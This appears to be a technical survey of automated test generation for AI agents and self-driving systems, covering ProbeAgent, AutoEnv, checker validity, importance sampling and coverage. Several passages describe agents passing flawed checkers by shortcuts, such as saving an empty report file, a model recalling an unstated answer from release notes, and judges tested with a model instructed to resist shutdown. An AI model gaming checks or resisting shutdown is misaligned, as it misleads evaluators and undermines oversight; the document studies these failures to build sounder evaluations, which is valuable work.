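A test that no model could pass from the instructions alone can help distinguish a model that has seen the answer from one that hasn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checker required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

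### Three checks before a test counts

ProbeAgent extends ProbeLLM, the tree search for questions that language models get wrong, to agents that act. It starts from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks, chosen because the target agent failed them in a first trial. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, then builds new tests from them. Each keeps the original question and required outcome but changes the setting or the practical demands. The builder has up to five rounds or 30 minutes to produce a test that passes three checks:

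1. Execution: the program runs the reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail.
2. Reading: the program inspects the checker's source for parts that are hidden or depend on something external.
3. Review: a second session of GPT-5.6-sol looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. It can read the files but not change them, so a rejected test goes back to the builder.

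Over 1,451 rounds, the execution check rejected 349 drafts and the reading check rejected none. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102, or 58%. A test may go through several rounds, so these figures count drafts, not separate tests. The table lists the reviewer's findings, and a draft can have more than one.

| Finding | Rounds |
|---|---|
| An agent could pass by a shortcut, without doing the real work | 565 |
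| The checker ignores the result that the user asked for | 323 |
| The checker enforces something the instruction never mentions | 255 |
| Solvers need a rule that the instruction leaves out | 220 |
| Nobody could follow the instruction as written | 92 |
| The task describes something that the test doesn't implement | 81 |
| The reviewer could not see some of the checker's tests | 59 |
| The environment gives away the solution | 51 |

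The execution check misses shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor the idle agent tries one. If a checker tests only whether a report file exists, the reference solution passes and the idle agent fails, as they should, but an agent that saves an empty file also passes.

A checker can easily catch an agent that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on τ²-bench, in which they removed one step from the reference solution or slightly changed one value. Of the 122 tasks whose checkers rejected an agent that did nothing, 33 had checkers that accepted at least one of these altered solutions. On average, those 33 checkers rejected only about half of the altered solutions.

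Huang and colleagues don't report any human review of the 638 rejected drafts, so some may have been sound. Rejecting a sound test wastes time, but it doesn't add a false failure to the results.

### Is it a hard task or a habit?

After a failed run, a language model reads the record and proposes an explanation that includes the wrong or missing action, where in the run the error occurred, what triggered it and what the agent should have done. For example, an agent might calculate a total correctly and then stop without saving the report.

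An agent that fails to save its result may have a habit of stopping once it has an answer, or something about that particular task may have caused the omission. Repeating the task won't help much to distinguish these explanations, since we would expect another failure under either one. ProbeAgent therefore builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the context. If the original task was to analyze a CSV file, a sibling might involve querying a database, but the agent would still have to save its result. Siblings have to pass the same three checks as other tests.

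Suppose an agent with the habit would repeat the error in 80% of siblings, and an agent without it in 10%. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the result on the first sibling gives 0.40 bits of information about which is right. The original task could give as much information only if the two hypotheses' predictions for it differed as sharply.

The program runs the agent up to three times in each sibling, and counts the sibling if the same error appears at least once. It then classifies the explanation:

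- Agent behaviour: the error recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings.
- Weak: it recurs in some, but in fewer than two-thirds.
- Task-specific: it recurs in none.
- Unverified: the agent has attempted fewer than three siblings.

With the figures above and three siblings, a result of "agent behaviour" is 32 times as likely if the agent has the habit as if it doesn't. A result of "task-specific" is about 91 times as likely if the agent doesn't have the habit.

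Each new kind of failure adds three sibling environments to the queue. After building three siblings in a row, the program must explore a new task from the category with the fewest tests so far. Huang and colleagues chose this rule over the upper confidence bound used in tree search because each search was limited to tens of environments. With 30 tests in total and two in a category, that category's exploration bonus would be about 1.3, above the maximum possible average reward of 1.

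The searches produced 239 explanations to test, and 119 of them reached sibling testing before the budget ran out.

| Result | Explanations | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrence in any sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| Weak recurrence | 26 | 21.8% |
| Agent behaviour | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

Even among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only 21% met the criterion for agent behaviour. A plausible explanation of one failed run is therefore weak evidence that the agent regularly behaves that way.

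But the test cannot show that an error labelled "task-specific" really is. The explanation may have been wrong, the sibling may have failed to reproduce the real trigger, or the habit may be too rare to show up. If the agent makes an error in a fifth of its runs, there is a 13% chance that the error never appears across three siblings with three runs each, and only a 48% chance that it meets the criterion for agent behaviour.

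### What the searches found

The experiments covered 22 agents, each pairing one of 15 language models with one of seven scaffolds. The agents produced 1,244 failures across 347 generated environments, and a single run can contain several failures.

ProbeAgent groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group. This separates failures that a broader category would combine. In one comparison of 961 failures, a category called "incomplete" contained 264 failures spread across 163 of ProbeAgent's groups. In these failures, some agents kept planning a tool call without making it, while others kept researching until time ran out and never created the file.

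Two people judged whether the group descriptions fitted 30 of the failures. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions from other groups. However, 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure, so they are not yet recurring patterns. Sibling tests support a finding of agent behaviour for only 33 groups.

To compare agents on identical tests, Huang and colleagues replayed some of the saved environments, leaving out the siblings, which the program had built to bring out one agent's particular error. In a pilot with 20 environments, every agent failed in ten, so pass rates in those ten could not separate the agents. The final comparison used 18 matched runs per agent on five environments. Failure rates ranged from 22.2% for Kimi K3 to 94.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the sample was too small to establish differences between successive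 versions of the same model.

In the replay, agents averaged between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens per run. Token use also varies with the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 with the Terminus 2 scaffold used the fewest tokens in the replay, but it averaged 19.8 million per run in a comparison of scaffolds during the original searches.

### AutoEnv: splitting a world into layers

ProbeAgent modifies existing tasks, whereas *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write whole game-like worlds. Each world has three layers that a tester can change separately.

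| Layer | What it contains | In the mouse's maze |
|---|---|---|
| BaseEnv | The rules, actions and rewards | Walls block the mouse, and cheese earns 1 |
| ObsEnv | What the agent can observe | The whole maze, or only nearby squares |
| SkinEnv | How observations appear | A description in words, or a picture |

A language model turns a short theme into a detailed description and then into a structured specification. Coding agents use the specification to write the three layers, along with a level generator and a program that checks the levels and estimates the highest possible reward. They run the code and fix errors until it works or they run out of attempts.

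The experiment started with 100 themes. A simple agent could run in 90 of the resulting environments without a crash, and 87 of those could also generate valid levels. The last check compared GPT-4o-mini with the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently scored higher, the program discarded the environment because its rewards were probably close to random. This left 65 environments, from which the researchers selected 36 with a total of 358 levels.

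The average cost was $4.12 per environment, or about $6.30 per environment that passed, if the average covers all 100 attempts. Human review of the themes seemed to help. Of the 25 themes that people had reviewed and edited, 80% led to valid environments, compared with 60% of the other 75. The reviewed themes also had a lower average cost.

Seven language models scored between 12% (GPT-4o-mini) and 49% (o3) of the estimated maximum reward. Selection partly explains this spread. The last check removed environments that ranked the two models it compared in the wrong order, and the researchers then excluded others that were too easy or too hard.

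That check could also remove useful tests of disposition. In a maze with the cheese away from the corner, a skilled mouse that seeks the corner will go straight there and score nothing, while a clumsy mouse may find the cheese by accident. A filter that keeps only environments where the more capable agent scores higher would discard this maze, even though it is a distinguishing level.

The layers are more useful for controlled comparisons. Changing one layer at a time shows how far an agent relies on the wording, which comparing different environments cannot do. In eight of the 36 environments, words have misleading meanings, so that poison may restore health and water reduce it. When Zhang and colleagues took ordinary environments and reversed only the words, keeping the rules the same, performance fell by 68.8%. Yet models scored higher in the eight environments written with misleading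 words (41%) than in the others (35%), probably because those eight were otherwise easier.

### How many generated tasks survive

Other systems build tasks for agents that work with software. *FACET* (2026) generates command-line tasks. Of the 7,446 candidates that entered its final validation, only 38% passed at the first attempt, but automatic repairs raised this to 82%, or 6,078 tasks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) began with 1,200 tasks and kept 912, or 76%.

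A high survival rate may mean that the tasks are good or that the checks are weak. Repair makes this harder to judge, because revising a task until it passes removes only the defects that the checks detect. In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), 95.7% of generated tasks passed with their reference solution, and 92.0% also passed a second quality check. Among the failures on that second check, 77% came from a checker that required more or less than the instruction did.

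Difficulty seems to be harder to get right than validity. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five language-model agents 45 minutes to write a new task based on an existing one. The new task had to be one that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro would solve in one to four of six attempts. Only 15% to 25% of the tasks met this condition.

The builders made some of the same mistakes. Each of them, at least once, added a twist that would have made the task harder, then explained it in the instruction to be fair, which removed the added difficulty. They also tested a draft once, made a large change and submitted the new version untested. In another experiment, one builder, Kimi K3, had four times as long and raised its score from 0.18 to 0.54 out of 1. Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to better calibration of difficulty, but Kimi K3 was also using its highest reasoning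 setting.

Some systems use trial runs to filter tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) keeps a task only if the reference solution works and an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts. This guards against impossible tasks but also removes hard ones. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a 26% chance of passing.

Like the learnability score, the filter discards tasks that the agent always fails because it has the wrong goal. A tester can keep these tasks by accepting a working reference solution as enough evidence that a task is possible.

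### One model as builder, judge and explainer

ProbeAgent uses GPT-5.6-sol to build tests, review them, explain failures and group related failures. GPT-5.6-sol is also one of the models being tested. The reviewer runs in a separate session from the builder, but it isn't fully independent because it may misread an instruction in the same way.

Suppose 10 of 100 tests contain a mistake and a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. If the reviewer rejects no sound tests, two faulty ones remain among 92, or about 2%. But if the builder and reviewer share a blind spot that accounts for half of the mistakes, the reviewer will miss all five of those and one of the other five. Six faulty tests then remain among 96, or about 6%, which is nearly three times as high.

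Huang and colleagues checked by hand 20 randomly chosen environments that had passed all three admission checks. One (5%) had a wrong expected answer, and six (30%) had either a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. In an ambiguous format, for example, the checker might require fields in an order that the instruction never specified. Because the sample is small, the true rate for the two problems combined could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

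Human and model reviewers also disagreed about SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter marked 286 of its 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined those tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and marked 200 as broken. Human engineers reviewed the same tasks and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI found the largest gap on checkers that test too little. The engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so broken tasks that the filter missed would not appear in either figure.

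Models can be stricter than human reviewers when checking tasks. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) reports 93% to 100% agreement between people and an automatic process at three stages of checking. In every disagreement, the automatic process had rejected a task that people considered sound.

Checkers written by language models also tend to be too strict. Zhang and colleagues had eight systems write checkers for 33 command-line tasks without seeing the reference solutions. The best system's checkers accepted only 45% of those solutions. The benchmarks' official checkers were more often too lenient. In 36 of 106 tasks from another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, they gave full marks to a solution with a piece missing.

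A checker that is too strict can make a capable agent look incompetent, and one that is too lenient can make an agent that cuts corners look reliable.

A judge can also be inconsistent. On the MCP-Atlas benchmark, a language-model judge changed its verdict in 72 of 500 tasks when it scored the same answer twice, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A tester should therefore have the judge rescore some answers before treating a change in score as a change in the agent.

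Running a checker on solutions whose quality is already known often leads to better checks. In one task, the agent must write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from sensor signals. One model-written checker tested only whether the program returned a point on the plate, so a program that always returned the centre passed. The checker written with Veritas simulated damage at three known points and rejected that program.

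*HERA* (2026) separates the roles further. The builder completes the checker before a separate solver attempts the task using only the public instructions and tools. The program then tests whether the checker rejects incorrect and incomplete results. This prevents the builder from fitting the checker to one successful run, though the builder and solver may still share a misunderstanding.

An audit of an agent's goals may have no reference solution, but models with known dispositions, like those used to test Bloom, can provide a similar check. If a judge gives the same score to a model instructed to resist shutdown and to one that accepts it, the judge isn't reliable enough to score the target.

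## Coverage, cost and comparisons between the methods

The better a search is at finding failures, the more its results exaggerate how often the agent fails in use. Suppose 99% of the situations an agent meets are ordinary, and it fails in them with probability 0.0001. The other 1% are hard, and it fails in them with probability 0.1. Its true failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011.

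A search that splits its tests evenly between ordinary and hard situations will see a failure rate of about 0.05, more than 45 times the true rate. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each failure by

weight = (share of the situation in use) / (share of the situation in the tests).

The weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for ordinary situations and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for hard ones. The weighted rate is then 0.5 × 1.98 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, which is again about 0.0011.

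The weighted search is also more precise than random sampling. In 1,000 random tests, the agent would fail about once on average, with a one-in-three chance of no failures. In 1,000 searched tests, it would fail about 50 times. The weighted search needs about a fifth as many tests for the same precision.

To weight the results, the tester has to know how often each situation occurs in use and how likely the search was to pick it. The second number is available for a random generator with adjusted settings, but it is usually impractical to calculate for tree search and MAP-Elites, because they choose levels based on earlier results. Every situation in which the agent can fail must also have some chance of being picked. If the search never tries the hard situations, the estimate will be 0.0001, one eleventh of the true value, however many tests it runs. The tester can guard against this by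 drawing a tenth of the tests at random from the situations that occur in use. If the weights take these draws into account, none can exceed 10.

Testers need weights only for claims about how often an agent fails in use, not for telling hypotheses apart. A corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese in Maze B 90% of the time, whatever the tester's reason for choosing that maze, so Bayes' rule can use the result without weighting.

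### Learning from weaker agents

Testers rarely know in advance which situations are hard for an agent, so Uesato and colleagues predicted them with the neural network they had trained on weaker versions of the agent. To find a failure in the finished agent, their program draws a batch of random starting conditions and runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted failure probability. It repeats this with new batches until the agent fails.

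The same predictions can help estimate the failure rate. The program draws starting conditions at random and keeps each with a probability that rises with its predicted failure probability, which makes the weights easy to calculate. The table shows how many episodes it took to find a failure and to estimate the failure rate, in a driving simulator and with the simulated humanoid. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The target for the failure rate was an estimate with a 95% probability of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

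| Task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14 times | 34 times |

The savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

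The weaker agents' failures have to be related to the final agent's, but they don't have to be equally frequent. A predictor that overestimates every failure probability by a factor of ten still ranks the starting conditions correctly. But if the final agent fails in a new way, the predictor may give low scores to the starting conditions that cause that failure. The tests will then rarely include them, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. For example, if early versions of a mouse got lost in long mazes, the search would favor long mazes. If the finished mouse navigates well but always heads for the corner, it will fail in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

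Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting each agent from the conditions in which it had failed during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five humanoids.

Better estimates also make it easier to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in its training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was over three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

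### Rare crashes in simulated traffic

In driving, the danger often depends on what other vehicles do over many steps. In work published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated traffic that behaves like recorded human traffic most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network makes one nearby vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

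(probability of the manoeuvre in real traffic) / (probability of the manoeuvre in the test).

Suppose a real driver would cut in at a given moment once in 1,000 times, and the test makes this happen half the time. A crash that follows the cut-in then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. Steps on which the traffic behaves naturally have a ratio of 1, so they don't affect the weight. If the program interfered at every step, the weight would be the product of hundreds of these ratios, and a few runs with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

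In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The vehicle crashed in about 1 in 300 of the searched tests, compared with about 1 in 6 million tests in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. The searched tests reached the required precision after about 91,000 runs, while natural traffic needed 190 million.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

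Testers usually choose dangerous manoeuvres using a surrogate, a model that stands in for the vehicle under test. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out that if the real vehicle crashes in situations its surrogate handles safely, the tests will rarely include those situations and may underestimate the crash rate. They combine several surrogates and adjust the mixture as results come in. In simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than using natural traffic or a single surrogate. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn that rare failures lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. Their own weighted method needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing.

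*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied weighted testing to Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. The tests covered about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban route and took around 936 hours. The estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. At that rate, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would have been enough for an estimate with a 30% margin of error. Weighted testing saves far more driving when the vehicle is nearly as safe as a human driver.

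The laps also revealed specific faults. For example, in one roundabout, the car replanned its path to avoid another vehicle and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends on how realistic the simulation is. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by the same group, explains how the researchers adjusted the frequency of human errors, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle, until the simulated crashes resembled real crash statistics. The simulated human crash rate came within 3% of the real one, but this is weak evidence of realism because the simulation was fitted to crash data. The researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that sensing errors would have caused.

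*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that importance sampling typically requires fully specified prior beliefs, detailed data or a validated simulation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) observes that some driving research reports failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. The lack of data is a bigger obstacle for language-model agents. Road traffic has decades of crash statistics, but nobody has comparable figures for how often an office agent will come across evidence of fraud or learn that it is about to be shut down.

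### What coverage figures leave out

Coverage is the share of a stated space that the tests have reached, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester says what the space is. Four kinds of coverage are common.

The simplest coverage measure counts combinations of parameter values. When there are too many to test, as with STELLAR's eight features of five values each, testers can cover every pair of values instead. There are 700 such pairs and each test covers 28, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough. These tests will probably miss a failure that requires three particular values, since only one combination in 125 has all three.

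*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes two measures of coverage for parameters that vary continuously. Dispersion is the radius of the largest region that contains no test. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If a tester puts the cheese in one quarter of the maze in half of the tests, the discrepancy for that quarter is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Either measure can also describe the situations an agent reaches during its runs, but full coverage is impossible if some situations can't be reached. A tester can instead stop when new tests barely increase coverage, though coverage can also level off because the search is stuck.

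A small gap between tests is reassuring only if the agent behaves similarly in similar situations. In a separate test of 14 basic driving skills, Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case would also pass nearby cases, and they use a smaller neighbourhood for riskier cases. Under this assumption, 36 cases are enough to certify, at 95% confidence, the response to a car cutting in. Without it, a tester who ran 36 random cases and saw no failures could say only that the failure rate is probably below 8%. The roundabout fault is a reason for caution about this assumption, because it occurred only when the two vehicles were in a specific relative position.

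Quality-diversity searches measure coverage by counting descriptor cells, for example as the share of cells in an archive that hold a level. This figure doesn't reflect anything the descriptors leave out, and it counts a cell with one tested level the same as a cell with a thousand.

Testers can also count distinct failure modes. This count is closer to what they want to know, but it depends on how they group the failures, as did the count of 11 weaknesses in the football system TiZero. It also doesn't indicate how many modes remain undiscovered.

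A classic formula from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, addresses this last problem:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (total failures seen).

ProbeAgent, the search for failures in software agents, recorded 1,244 failures, and 361 of its groups contained only one failure. The formula therefore gives a 361/1,244, or 29%, chance that the next failure would be of a new kind. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes independent draws from an unchanging source, while ProbeAgent is designed to move between old and new kinds of failure. Splitting the groups more finely would also raise the estimate.

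Even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only failures the search could have found. If a generator always puts the cheese in the top-left corner, the estimated chance of finding a new kind of failure will eventually fall to about zero, even if the mouse has the wrong goal.

Corso and colleagues also treat a bound on the failure rate as a form of coverage. Under the general inequality they give, it would take about 18,400 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The exact formula for independent random runs requires only 299, so the choice of formula can affect the number of runs needed as much as the choice of search algorithm can.

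### Comparisons under similar budgets

Corso and colleagues compare search algorithms mainly by what they require. Black-box optimisers need only a score for each complete test, but the space they search grows exponentially with the length of the test. Path planners can reuse the beginnings of earlier tests, but they usually need a simulator that can replay those beginnings exactly. Reinforcement learning handles randomness and long tests, though it may need many runs and careful tuning. Importance sampling is the main choice for estimating the probability of a rare failure.

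*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and each method adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random testing draws the errors from a fixed distribution. Adaptive stress testing, which here uses a neural network instead of tree search, learns to choose errors that cause collisions and are as likely as possible. Diffusion-based failure sampling generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains its generator on those.

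| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Hours for test runs | Test runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 | 2,000 | 26.2 | 0% | No collisions for about $31 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 5.5 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.9 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Stress testing found by far the most collisions, but Warner and colleagues warn that these collisions can all follow a similar pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found collisions that were more varied and much more likely to occur. The table counts only the test runs. Before the main experiment, the researchers also tried 15 settings for stress testing, at 300 runs each. Those 4,500 runs are more than three times the method's training and test runs combined.

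Random testing found no collisions in 2,000 runs, but it is the only one of the three methods whose unweighted results put an upper limit on the failure rate. From those runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.15% for this scenario and distribution of errors.

*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools for selecting road tests that a simulated car would fail. All five used the same 36 collections of tests, 32,580 tests in all. They could learn from 80% of each collection and had to choose from the rest. The car failed 80% of the tests chosen by the best tool, ITS4SDC, compared with 38% of those chosen at random. ITS4SDC also needed less than half as much simulation time per failure. The tools did not clearly differ in the variety of roads they selected.

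This score is harder to interpret because the tools chose how many tests to select. One tool selected 14 on average, with a failure rate of 74%, while ITS4SDC selected 68. A pass-or-fail result also gives at most 0.72 bits of information if the car fails 80% of the time, but up to 0.96 bits if it fails 38%.

Comparisons also differ in what they hold equal. Rutherford and colleagues gave their method and ACCEL about the same computing time in some experiments and the same number of training updates in others. In their fast simulator, extra runs took little time compared with training. One version of ACCEL used three times as many environment interactions as ordinary ACCEL. If the agent's runs were slow, a different method could win the same comparison.

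None of these experiments covers all five families, and none measures how much each method reduces uncertainty about rival hypotheses. Moss and colleagues compared tree search with random testing, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared quality-diversity search with random testing, but the two studies used different systems and scores. A fair test would give all five families the same target agents with known goals and the same number of runs, then measure how often a tester identified each agent's goal correctly.

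### The five families side by side

| Family | What it needs | What it optimises | Coverage claim it supports | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural generation with random sampling | A generator and a scoring rule | Nothing, in the basic version | A bound on the average failure rate over the generator's levels | Many agent runs when the levels of interest are rare | It never produces the levels that matter |
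| Monte Carlo tree search | Decisions that the program can replay, and a reward | Average reward, usually for likely failures | A list of failures found, with no claim about the rest | Hundreds or thousands of runs before the averages are useful | It returns many versions of one failure |
| Quality-diversity search | Descriptors, a quality score and a way to alter levels | The best level in each cell | The share of descriptor cells filled | Runs to fill the cells, plus repeats to remove lucky results | The descriptors omit the feature that matters |
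| Unsupervised environment design | A learning agent, or a reference agent for a frozen target | Regret or learnability | A limit on worst-case regret, if training reaches equilibrium | Training agents, or running the target repeatedly in each level | Poor regret estimates favour levels the agent has mastered |
| Bayesian experimental design | Hypotheses, prior probabilities and predictions | Expected information gain | The uncertainty that remains among the listed hypotheses | Writing the hypotheses and calculating their predictions | It settles on a wrong answer because the right one is not listed |

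### When each run takes hours

The total cost of a test campaign is roughly

(number of runs × cost per run) + cost of searching + cost of building and checking levels.

Suppose a tester can answer a question with either 40 random runs or 20 runs chosen by a three-hour calculation. If each run takes a second, the random runs finish in 40 seconds, so the calculation isn't worth doing. If each run takes two hours, the random runs take 80 hours and the chosen ones take 43, including the calculation.

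Long runs rule out some methods. At two hours per run, the 5,000 runs that Moss and colleagues gave each method would take almost 14 months, and the 300 failure-free runs that support a failure rate below 1% would take 25 days. With language models, writing a test can cost far less than running an agent in it. ProbeLLM's test cases cost less than ten cents each, whereas some agents in ProbeAgent's replay averaged over three million input tokens per run.

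Several hybrids therefore do most of their searching with something easier to run than the target agent. For Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, finding a failure took an average of 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, which took another 70 minutes to train. DSAGE's surrogate also reduces the number of agent runs. Feng and colleagues trained their traffic in simulation before using the test tracks, where each run required a real car.

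For a language-model agent, a tester could search with a smaller model or an earlier version of the target. Like a search with the driving surrogates, this will tend to miss failures that only the target has, so the tester should reserve some of the target's runs for levels chosen at random.

Testers can also save time by reusing part of a run. Suppose an agent works for an hour and 50 minutes before it reaches a decision that would reveal its goal, and then needs ten minutes to finish. A tester who saves the state just before the decision can try ten versions of the ending in about three and a half hours, instead of 20 hours for ten full runs. But all ten versions share a history, so together they provide less evidence than ten independent runs would.

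Adaptive tests need fewer runs than random tests, so they are the better choice when each run is expensive. They can take longer, though, because the runs are done one after another, so random tests are better when time is short. With 50 computers, a tester could finish 100 random two-hour runs in four hours, while 30 adaptive runs of the same length would take 60 hours.

A tester could also combine the families. A generator could produce 10,000 levels, and a quality-diversity archive could keep a few hundred varied ones. The tester would then run models of each hypothesis in those levels to estimate each level's expected information gain, and run the target only in the best 20, plus ten chosen at random. The target would need 30 runs, or 60 hours at two hours each, but someone would still have to build the models and check that the chosen levels work.
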